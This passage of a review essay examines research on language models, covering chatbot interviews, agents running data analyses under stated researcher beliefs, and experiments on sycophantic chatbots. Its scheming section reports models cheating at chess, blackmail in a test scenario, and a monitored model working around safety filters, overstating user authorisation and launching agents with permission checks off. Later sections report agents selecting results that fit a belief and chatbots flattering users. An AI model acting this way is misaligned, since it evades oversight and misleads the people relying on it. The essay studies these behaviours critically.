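The model gets the difference between the groups exactly right, but the simulation makes a result that could easily be chance look like a firm finding. Santurkar and colleagues found that one model put nearly all its probability on a single answer, which makes this explanation plausible. Another possible explanation is that some of the original studies were too small to detect a real effect.

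A prompt can also give away the hypothesis. In most experiments, each person sees one version of a story and doesn't know what differs in the others. A prompt that describes both versions, or asks whether a doctor's gender affects the respondent's trust, reveals what the researcher is testing. Even a single version may resemble published studies in the model's training text. The model may then produce the result that a reader of psychology papers would expect, an effect similar to the one Orne described in human volunteers. Cui and colleagues found the simulations sensitive to socially charged subjects such as race and gender, where the hypothesis is often easy to guess.

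Another danger is that changing one detail also changes what the model infers about everything else. If a researcher asks a simulated customer whether he would buy a coffee at $3 or at $9, the higher price suggests an airport or a luxury hotel, and perhaps a richer customer. The researcher thinks she has varied only the price, but she has also changed the customer's situation. People can make the same inferences when they read a short scenario, but in a real shop they can see where they are.

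Models can also fail to respond to changes that matter to people. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) reworded questions slightly in ways that greatly changed their meaning. The models' answers then differed notably from people's, even when the model was CENTAUR, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human answers for every new use. That removes much of the saving from using a model, but without the check, a researcher who writes a scenario to suit her theory could mistake the simulated result for independent support.

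### Ape language and AI scheming

Some of the most consequential interviews with chatbots test for *scheming*, or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Everyone who wrote the paper worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

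Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which became famous as evidence that she could combine words. Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, but when he documented every interaction and counted the signs, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of requests for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results in 1979.

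Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in research on scheming: too much reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and language that assumes the model has intentions. In one well-known story, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a test designed to keep out bots. People who retell the story less often mention that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model.

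In another experiment, a model blackmailed a fictional employee, but the researchers had written the scenario to leave it no other way to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggest comparing such scenarios with harmless ones that have the same structure. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better might waver between the two without seeming dangerous.

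Summerfield and colleagues accept some of the evidence. When researchers set models to play chess against a powerful program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues agree that o3 often cheated, but object that the study also counted as hacks some moves that were merely unexpected and could just be bad chess.

They also answer several objections they expect from other researchers, including that a single case is enough when the worst outcome would be catastrophic. They reply that one bad line call doesn't show whether a tennis player cheats or made a mistake. This is a fair point about how often a behaviour occurs, but one clear case can prove that a model is capable of it, provided the researcher did not supply the crucial step.

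Another objection is that chimpanzees stayed the same while AI models improve quickly. Summerfield and colleagues accept this, and agree that a study could be obsolete by the time researchers have run every control condition. They are less persuasive when they argue that a model that schemes when told to is much less worrying because people can tell an obedient model what to do. How worrying it is depends on who gives the instructions, and they concede that an obedient model could still do harm.

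One answer to the criticism from Summerfield and colleagues is to watch models doing ordinary work, where no researcher has written a scenario to tempt them. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it launched other AI agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, and found no long-term strategic deception. Summerfield and colleagues ask for this kind of count, although it can only include cases that the monitoring caught.

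### Safeguards for interviewers

The simplest safeguard is neutral wording, but this is harder than it sounds. One opening question in Anthropic's interviews was "How do you feel about your lack of long-horizon memory?" The word "lack" presents the model's memory as a loss, and "feel" assumes that the model has feelings. Asking whether the model has a view on how its memory works would be less leading.

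Since no wording is perfectly neutral, a researcher can also ask the question in reverse, as Adas and colleagues did. If a model agrees both that it minds being switched off and that it doesn't, neither answer is good evidence. Anthropic's positive and negative interviewers serve a similar purpose and also show how much the interviewer influences the answers.

Using several interviewers helps only if they differ in what they expect. Anthropic varied its automated interviewers' style and persona, but they were all Claude models questioning another Claude model, so they may share assumptions whatever their persona. People who disagree about AI consciousness would provide a stronger test. Summerfield and colleagues suggest "adversarial collaborations", in which researchers with opposing views design a study together. They also suggest publishing the planned analysis in advance. Someone who doesn't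 know the hypothesis could also ask the questions, much as Pfungst had Hans questioned by people who didn't know the answers.

Blinded coding helps keep researchers from reading their expectations into the answers. The people who label the transcripts should not know the hypothesis or which version of the prompt produced each answer. The interviewer's questions often reveal the version, so researchers may need to show only the replies. The same precautions apply when a model labels the transcripts, because a hypothesis described in its instructions can influence its labels.

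## Researchers' beliefs in AI-run data analysis

Researchers can now give an AI agent a dataset and a question and have it do the whole analysis. An agent is a language model with software that lets it write code, run it, read the results and decide what to try next. A researcher who tells an agent what she believes might affect its statistics, just as an interviewer's expectations can affect a chatbot's answers. She could then easily mistake the result for independent evidence.

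Her beliefs can have this effect because there is more than one way to analyse a dataset. Someone has to decide which people to include, how to measure each quantity and which other factors to adjust for. *Researcher degrees of freedom* are defensible choices like these that can lead to different results from the same data.

### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same international survey data and asked each to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The teams' estimates ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones.

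Engzell (2023) objects in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight* that the teams were testing several hypotheses rather than one. They could measure immigration as a *stock* (the share of residents born abroad) or a *flow* (migration over a period), and could study support for any of six policies. A country can have many foreign-born residents but few new arrivals, so two teams with opposite results could both be right.

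Before the analysis, the organisers asked the researchers whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, compared these views with the 1,253 estimates that 71 of the teams produced. Estimates from pro-immigration teams averaged 0.014, those from moderate teams −0.008 and those from anti-immigration teams −0.019, where zero means that immigration makes no difference.

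The gap between the two extremes was therefore only 0.033, but it grew to 0.085 when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for differences between the teams, mainly in academic discipline. Combinations of five design choices, including whether to measure stock or flow and which countries to study, accounted for 68% of the adjusted gap. Other participants, who reviewed the designs without seeing the results, gave lower marks to teams at both extremes than to moderates.

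Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) dispute the finding in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*. They say a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted it, and that the effect is no longer significant once they correct the error. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, each of these teams was the only one in its discipline category, so adjusting for discipline left no similar team to compare it with. Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that there was no coding error and that their conclusions need no correction.

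The two sides also checked the result differently. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found a significant effect in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). Auspurg and Brüderl ran 81 alternatives and found no significant effect in any. The influence of researchers' views in this dataset is plausible but not established, because only nine teams were anti-immigration and the result depends on how one adjusts for discipline.

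### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave the same immigration data to AI agents in July 2026. Some agents received a prompt describing a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought that immigration undermines support for welfare. Others received the opposite views. Both prompts asked for a rigorous analysis, and neither asked for a particular result. Each agent then worked as follows:

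1. It fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, and could see the results of all earlier rounds.
2. It picked one of the 100 models as its main finding.
3. A second agent checked the statistics and repaired them where necessary.
4. A reviewer agent, running on another company's model, passed or failed the analysis.

The researchers ran 20 agents for each belief. They did the same for three other questions, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. Opposing beliefs led to different conclusions on all four questions.

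| Gap between the two sides on immigration | Human teams | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Z statistic | 0.6 | 5.7 |

The agents reproduced 72% of the human gap in estimates. A gap of 0.020 means that the two sides' estimates of the change in welfare support differ by two points for each one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population. The Z statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, and researchers usually call a result significant if Z is above about 2 or below about −2. The agents' gap in Z statistics was about nine times the human gap.

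The human baseline is weaker than it appears in the table. Miao and colleagues sorted 42 teams by whether they expected the hypothesis to be true, and used the label "anti-immigration" for those that did. But someone who favours immigration may still expect it to erode support for welfare. The agents' Z statistics also come from one model picked out of 100, whereas the human teams reported 897 models between them. Some of the amplification may result from that difference in reporting.

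Miao and colleagues ran a test that doesn't depend on the human teams. They reassigned the immigration figures at random among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes to welfare. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.008 in the direction of their assigned beliefs, so the agents' choices must have produced the gap.

### How the bias entered

The researchers had a record of every model that each agent tried, which studies of human teams usually lack. In the first round, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between their results then widened from round to round as the agents tried different kinds of analysis, a process that Miao and colleagues call *exploration*. It widened again when each agent picked its main finding, a step they call *selection*. Both steps contributed substantially to the gap on all four questions.

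The choice between stock and flow measures of immigration shows how exploration worked. Models that used stocks mostly gave negative results, while those that used flows tended to give positive ones. The odds that an agent used a flow measure were 2.2 times as high with the pro-immigration prompt as with the anti-immigration one.

The agents' notes show the same process. Two agents with opposite beliefs ran almost the same simple model and got a small negative effect. The anti-immigration agent recorded it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned more adjustments. The criticism is sensible, but an unbiased analyst would make it whatever the result.

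Across the four questions, 137 of the 160 final reports (86%) passed the AI review, and neither side failed significantly more often. In a sample of 40 reports, 31 were passed by at least two of three people with PhD-level statistical training, though the three often disagreed with one another. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model but not the other 99 models, so they could not detect selection. The pass rate is also for reports that another agent had already repaired.

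### A stated belief and an instruction to find support

A month earlier, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had reported a seemingly contradictory result in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, using the same hypothesis and survey. They ran two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each under three conditions. The first prompt stated no belief. The second described a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and wants tougher laws. The third told the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis".

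| Runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis | No stated belief | Anti-immigration belief | Instruction to find support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 3 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief made almost no difference to the estimates, which averaged −0.008 without it and −0.007 with it for both agents. The agents seemed to change their methods. For example, Claude Code included more countries, and Codex more often adjusted for fixed differences between countries and years, but no single change was statistically detectable. The small rises in favourable verdicts could also be due to chance, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a real effect.

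Telling Claude Code to find support raised its share of favourable verdicts from 10% to 90% but changed its estimates much less. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who read only the conclusions would therefore have thought the evidence much stronger than it was.

Alizadeh and colleagues say the change happened because Claude Code avoided committing to a rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring four of six estimates to be significantly negative. Plans with an explicit rule fell from 11 to 8 out of 20. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their figures imply that none of the 11 runs with a rule supported the hypothesis originally, whereas at least 6 of the 8 did after the instruction. Writing down a rule therefore did little to prevent the change, perhaps because the agent often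 didn't apply it. Only 2 of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, down from 10.

### What could explain the conflict

The two studies differed in several ways that could explain why a belief changed the estimates in one but not the other.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Against immigration and no stated belief |
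| How the prompt gave the belief | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One opening sentence |
| Choice of methods | Revised over ten rounds with results visible | Planned before any analysis |
| Estimate compared | One model picked from 100 | Average of all models in a run |
| Main agent | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 |

The most important difference is probably when the agents made their choices. Miao and colleagues found almost no gap in the first round, before the agents had seen any results. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents had to write a plan at that stage and then follow it, so they had less chance to steer towards a result. They also knew from the prompt that an earlier study had found no general effect. Averaging all the models in a run would then hide any bias in which result an agent chose to emphasise.

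Comparing agents given one belief only with agents given none would also make an effect harder to see. If opposite beliefs shift the estimate equally in opposite directions, this comparison captures only half the gap between them. It may capture even less here, because 71% of the acceptable models in Miao and colleagues' study gave negative estimates anyway, so an anti-immigration agent had less need to search for a different analysis.

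Differences between the AI models are a less likely explanation, though newer models may be harder to influence. Miao and colleagues repeated their experiment using Codex with GPT-5.4 and found a similar gap. They also found a gap when they told every agent in advance which measures of immigration and welfare support to use.

A third study, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), suggests that beliefs alone usually have a limited effect. Bertran and colleagues also gave agents positive or negative expectations about a hypothesis. The difference between the two conditions was modest compared with the effect of stronger prompts, which Miao and colleagues describe as explicit prompting to inflate estimates.

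Agents can also disagree when nobody has given them a belief. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. For one hypothesis, on trading volume, 95% of the variation in estimates came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or in shares. Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the disagreement. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced it sharply, but largely because the agents copied those reports. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right answer.

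An experiment to settle the conflict would use the same AI model and data throughout, and give agents a pro-immigration belief, an anti-immigration belief or none. Half of each group would have to fix their analysis before seeing any results, and the other half would revise it over ten rounds. The researchers would record every statistical model the agents ran, the chosen finding and the verdict, and would repeat everything on shuffled data. If the gap between the belief groups depends on seeing results, it should appear only among the agents that revise their analysis. If it depends more on the wording of the belief, it should appear in both halves.

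About 100 runs per condition would be enough to reliably detect a rise in favourable verdicts from 10% to 25%. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per run, and at that price all 12 conditions would cost about $2,000.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a way to detect selective analysis, which they call the *m-value* (for "multiverse", the set of analyses that someone could reasonably have run). A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and measures how unusual the data would be if there were no effect. An m-value keeps the data fixed and measures how unusual the reported result is among other defensible analyses:

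m = 2 × min(share of analyses with a result as low or lower, share with a result as high or higher)

The formula doubles the smaller share because a result can be extreme in either direction. Suppose agents run 1,000 defensible analyses of whether rent caps reduce house-building, and two economists each publish a result:

| Published Z statistic | Analyses as low or lower | Analyses as high or higher | m-value |
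|---|---|---|---|
| −4.0 | 15 | 985 | 2 × 0.015 = 0.03 |
| −1.0 | 450 | 550 | 2 × 0.45 = 0.90 |

The first result is highly significant by the usual standard (p < 0.001), but only 15 of the 1,000 analyses gave a result as strongly negative, so readers have reason to ask why the economist chose that analysis. The second result is not significant, but it is typical of what the data show.

To apply the method to the immigration study, Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 models that had passed review, from agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral prompts. If the human teams had picked their analyses at random from this set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' and 16.7% of the agents' had an m-value below 0.05.

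Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by the human teams. Another possibility is that people use sound methods that agents rarely try. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never used, and Gao and Xiao found that agents explored a narrower range of methods than people. A low m-value is therefore a reason to look more closely at an analysis, but it doesn't prove that the result is wrong, because a correct analysis will also have a low m-value if most of the agents make the same mistake.

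### False findings from text labelled by models

Researchers also use language models to produce the data they analyze. A political scientist might have a model label thousands of speeches as left-wing or right-wing and then test whether two parties differ. The choice of model and prompt wording adds further degrees of freedom before the statistical analysis begins.

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how the choice of model and prompt can change a study's findings. They used 18 models to produce 13 million labels for 37 labelling tasks from published social science. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with these labels, treating the results from human labels as correct. When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one for 94.4% of hypotheses. When the human labels did show a significant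 difference, at least one combination hid it for 98.1% of hypotheses, and at least one reversed its direction for 68.3%.

The 94.4% figure shows how often someone who tried every combination could find a false result, not how often honest researchers get one. By chance alone, 60 independent tests that each have a 5% risk of a false positive would produce at least one 95% of the time. A researcher who stops adjusting the prompt once the labels "look right" may be doing a milder version of this search without realising it.

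Even without such a search, a single reasonable combination led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models tested and 50% with the smallest. Models missed real differences more often than they produced false ones. Careful prompt-writing did little to reduce the risk. Using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, but a sample that small can easily miss a real difference.

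### Models that favour their own guesses

An agent may also look for confirmation of its own guess. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failing to Falsify* with Wason's number game. The model played the game itself, whereas in Batista and Griffiths's version the chatbot supplied examples to a human player. In each of up to 45 turns, the model stated a guess at the hidden rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the rule.

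All eleven model set-ups ran more tests that fitted their current guess than tests that contradicted it, nine of them by about two to one or more. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B ran about one contradicting test for every seven fitting ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran about two for every three and had the highest success rate, at 73%. GPT-4o ran one for every four and succeeded in 11% of games.

The hidden rules were generally broad. Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy, which is to test examples that fit the current guess, misleads in such cases, so models had to test examples that didn't fit their guess to discover that it was too narrow.

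The researchers then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first was to take a property of the model's last example and construct an opposite. The second was to work out two rules at once, one for the numbers that fitted and one for those that didn't. In the six set-ups that reasoned before answering, the instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. In the five that didn't, the average was 19% without the instructions, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

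## Experiments with chatbots that agree with the user

Researchers test how a chatbot's agreement affects people by randomly assigning them to chatbots that respond in different ways and comparing their views afterwards. Measuring how often a chatbot agrees doesn't show these effects.

The effect an experiment finds depends on what it compares the agreeing chatbot with. Suppose tenants would rate their support for rent caps at 60 out of 100 without any chat, 62 after talking to an agreeing chatbot and 50 after talking to one that argues back. An experiment with only the two chatbots would find a gap of 12 points, although agreement added just 2 of them. The best-known experiments compare only these two kinds of chatbot. Fewer include a neutral chatbot, an ordinary one or a group with no chat, and their results are more mixed.

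### Advice from 11 models and from people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approve of what users have done or plan to do. They took 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, nearly all of them on Reddit, and had a model judge label each answer. Their score counts only answers with an explicit verdict:

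action endorsement rate = approving answers / (approving answers + disapproving answers)

Human answers affirmed users' actions 39% of the time. Cheng and colleagues write that the models did so "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeats the figure as "49 percent more likely". The 49 must be a difference in percentage points, since a preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title lists model rates from 77% to 94%, with an average of about 87%. A relative increase of 49% would put the models at only about 58% (39% × 1.49). The Decoder, a technology news site, also interprets the results as percentage points, with the models 38 to 55 points above people. The models' average rate was more than twice the human rate.

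The score leaves out most of the answers, because most gave no explicit verdict. The counts in the preprint show what happens when they are included:

| Share of all answers | People | Average of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly approved | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly disapproved | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 69% | 72% |

On average, the models approved about twice as often as people did, though Mistral-7B and Qwen approved about as often as people. The models also hardly ever told anyone they were wrong, and this was a larger difference from people.

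For a second test, Cheng and colleagues selected 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault, so the human rate of clearing the poster was 0% by design. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases. Tossing a coin would clear about 50%, so this figure alone doesn't show whether the models were flattering the posters or judging poorly. The Reddit verdicts are also a questionable standard, since the voters heard only one side of each dispute and may not share most people's values. Cheng and colleagues report that their results held when they used online workers' judgments instead.

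The third test used 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. When the models gave a verdict, they endorsed the action 47% of the time, but there were no human answers for comparison.

### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man tells relatives about his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering hosted by his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four disputes, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that agreed with either GPT-4o or the Reddit users.

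In the third experiment, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4o, both polite, and told one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour. The table gives the approving group's average minus the disapproving group's.

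| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, these differences mean that participants felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects may be smaller than in the imagined disputes because people have already made up their minds about their own conflicts, while someone reading about a stranger's Christmas has little information besides the chatbot's reply.

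Neither the tone of the reply nor its label made a significant difference to either rating. People who thought a human had written the reply trusted it more and rated it more highly, but it did not sway them more. A notice that advice comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to offer much protection. Whether people considered the adviser objective mattered more, since approval had a stronger effect on those who did.

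One possible reason for the effects is that the approving chatbot mentioned how the other person might see things in fewer than 10% of its messages, much less often than the disapproving one did.

### What the disapproving chatbot contributed

These differences could come from approval, disapproval or both. Participants gave their ratings only after the chat, and every group had a chat, so the experiments can't show that anyone became more convinced. Cheng and colleagues considered using a neutral chatbot, but found that people often took its replies as tacit approval.

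*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. For the neutral chatbot, GPT-4o wrote replies without being told to take a side, and a second request to the model removed any validating language. In a study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues' experiments did not measure exactly the same outcomes, but the result suggests that much of the gap they found may have come from the disapproving chatbot.

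The live chat experiment also did not establish who was right in each conflict. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and turned away 881 of 1,713 recruits because they had no closely matching experience. Some of the remaining participants had probably done nothing wrong, so approval would have been accurate for them and the other chatbot's criticism would have been distorted.

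Nobody checked whether participants later apologised to anyone. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that people in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person. After a disapproving reply from the chatbot, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after an approving one. This is a large difference, but nobody had to send the message, and the instructions asked the writers to explain why they were right or wrong.

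The age of the models matters less here than in the comparison with human advice, because GPT-4o only wrote the replies that the experimenters asked for. A person who reads "you did nothing wrong" may react in much the same way whichever model wrote it. Newer models may give such replies less often, however. To check that their approving chatbot was realistic, Cheng and colleagues gave the participants' conversations to unmodified versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Both endorsed the users' actions at rates much closer to the approving chatbot's than to the disapproving one's. The conversations already contained replies from the experimental chatbots, so this check only approximates what the unmodified models would have done from the start.

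### Political attitudes and self-regard

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring reinforcement, because the researchers asked people for their views before and after the chat. Their three experiments, with 3,285 Americans, covered gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the design. The 1,083 people in the first experiment talked to one of four versions of GPT-4o:

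- one with no special instructions
- one told to validate their perspective
- one told to question their beliefs and open them up to other views
- one that talked about owning cats and dogs

The pet chat is a useful comparison because people in that group also answered the questions twice and talked with a chatbot, but the chatbot didn't discuss gun control. The second experiment repeated the design with GPT-5 and the other three issues.

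After brief conversations with the validating chatbots about political issues like abortion and immigration, people held more extreme attitudes and were more certain of them. The disagreeable chatbots had the opposite effects. The validating chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated the user or only disagreed. The one-sided facts mainly drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation mainly affected how much they enjoyed the chat. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery experiment, too, the choice of examples seemed to matter more than praise. If a company removed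 the compliments from its chatbot but left the selective evidence, the chatbot might therefore be less pleasant but almost as misleading.

The measurements were taken right after the chat, so they can't show whether the attitudes lasted. People who have just heard several arguments for their side may be more certain only because those arguments are fresh in their minds.

### Ordinary chatbots compared with no chatbot

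Few users instruct a chatbot to validate them, so the effect of a standard chatbot matters more in practice. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard chatbots on political attitudes. Only chatbots instructed to agree or disagree changed people's views, and they did so only some of the time.

An ordinary chatbot may be more likely to side with the user when the subject is personal. The tests of models showed that many chatbots give neutral replies on political issues, but those in Cheng and colleagues' comparison rarely disapproved of a user's conduct. The same model might give both sides of the gun control debate and then take the user's side in a quarrel with a flatmate. It may therefore have little effect on people's politics but still judge their personal disputes poorly.

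In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it favoured the user's side. It also made them more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves. Some of this confidence was justified, because their accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. But confidence also rose in tasks that depend on personal preferences, where it can't be checked against a correct answer. A chatbot can therefore make people surer of a decision while moving them away from their first inclination, and researchers who measured only confidence could mistake this for reinforcement of the original view.

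In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Sharma, Liao and Xiao compared chatbots with conventional web search, which is often the realistic alternative for someone who wants information. Across two experiments with 272 people, participants searched in a more one-sided way when they used a chatbot, and even more so when the chatbot voiced their own opinion. The users' own questions also contributed, much as in Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy. The study used an early generation of chatbots, and search engines now often include AI-written summaries, so the gap may be different today.

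### Three weeks of agreement

Most of these experiments involved a single short chat. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a longer experiment in early 2026, assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics about doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers selected these topics because uncritical approval could do the most harm there.

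The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. Differences are in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect.

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from the chatbot, relative to friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | No |
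| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | +0.11 | No (p = 0.08) |

Social satisfaction dropped from 5.70 to 5.51 on a 7-point scale. Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to examine this outcome but classed it as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated. They suggest that the sycophantic chatbot raised people's standards for their friends. With the neutral chatbot, people rated other humans 0.56 points higher than the chatbot on how well they felt understood. This gap was only 0.13 points with the sycophantic chatbot, and its narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

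In a separate study of 592 people, those who had discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic chatbot in a single chat expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand it would take slightly more effort. They were also more likely to feel they had talked about it enough. If people act on that feeling, they will miss the conversations most likely to correct a chatbot's one-sided advice. Participants in the three-week trial showed no sign of spending less time with others, though the trial didn't measure what they talked about.

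People who used the sycophantic chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the neutral one. Certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The mathematical models described earlier predict that repeated agreement makes a belief steadily stronger. This trial did not test that prediction directly, because the chatbot had no memory of earlier sessions and people could pick a new topic each time. A direct test would have to follow one belief through many conversations, preferably with the chatbot's memory switched on.

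The lack of an effect on self-rating also contrasts with Rathje and colleagues' finding that validation made people think themselves further above average. One possible reason is that a boost straight after a chat fades by the time of a final survey. Another is that validating someone's politics has a different effect from approving of their doubtful decisions.

### Conversations with people afterwards

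A chatbot that agrees with its users might also affect how they treat the next person who disagrees with them. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, tested this with 83 people. Participants discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment with a chatbot that reinforced their view, opposed it or gave an argument on each side. They then discussed the same question in a text chat with a research assistant, who followed a script, disagreeing with everyone at first and gradually working towards a consensus.

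| | Reinforcing chatbot | Balanced chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their stance after the chatbot | 33% | 31% | 59% |
| Agreed with the person, share of exchanges | 49% | 39% | 31% |

The opposing chatbot changed significantly more minds than the balanced one. It also changed more minds than the reinforcing chatbot (16 of 27 people against 9 of 27). Song and colleagues call this second difference significant in their summary table but not significant in their results section, and the counts support the results section.

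The reinforcing chatbot changed people's stance about as often as the balanced one did, but this is weak evidence about whether it reinforced their views. The study's measure recorded only whether someone supported the statement, opposed it or took no clear side, so a supporter who became much more certain would count as unchanged.

More surprisingly, the second row of the table shows that people who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement with their human partner most often, although flattery might be expected to make them stubborn. Song and colleagues suggest that they had picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner. This is possible, though polite phrases such as "you make a good point" don't mean that a person has been persuaded. Only the difference between the reinforcing and opposing groups was significant, and the test made it look more certain than it is by treating about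 500 exchanges from 83 people as independent. Every group used a chatbot, so it is also unclear whether the reinforcing chatbot made people more agreeable or the opposing one made them less so.

The experiment used GPT-3.5, a model several years old, and an abstract question on which few people have strong feelings. The opposing chatbot might have changed fewer minds on abortion. (The next section deals with chatbots that argue against a user's belief.)

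### Whether people prefer agreement

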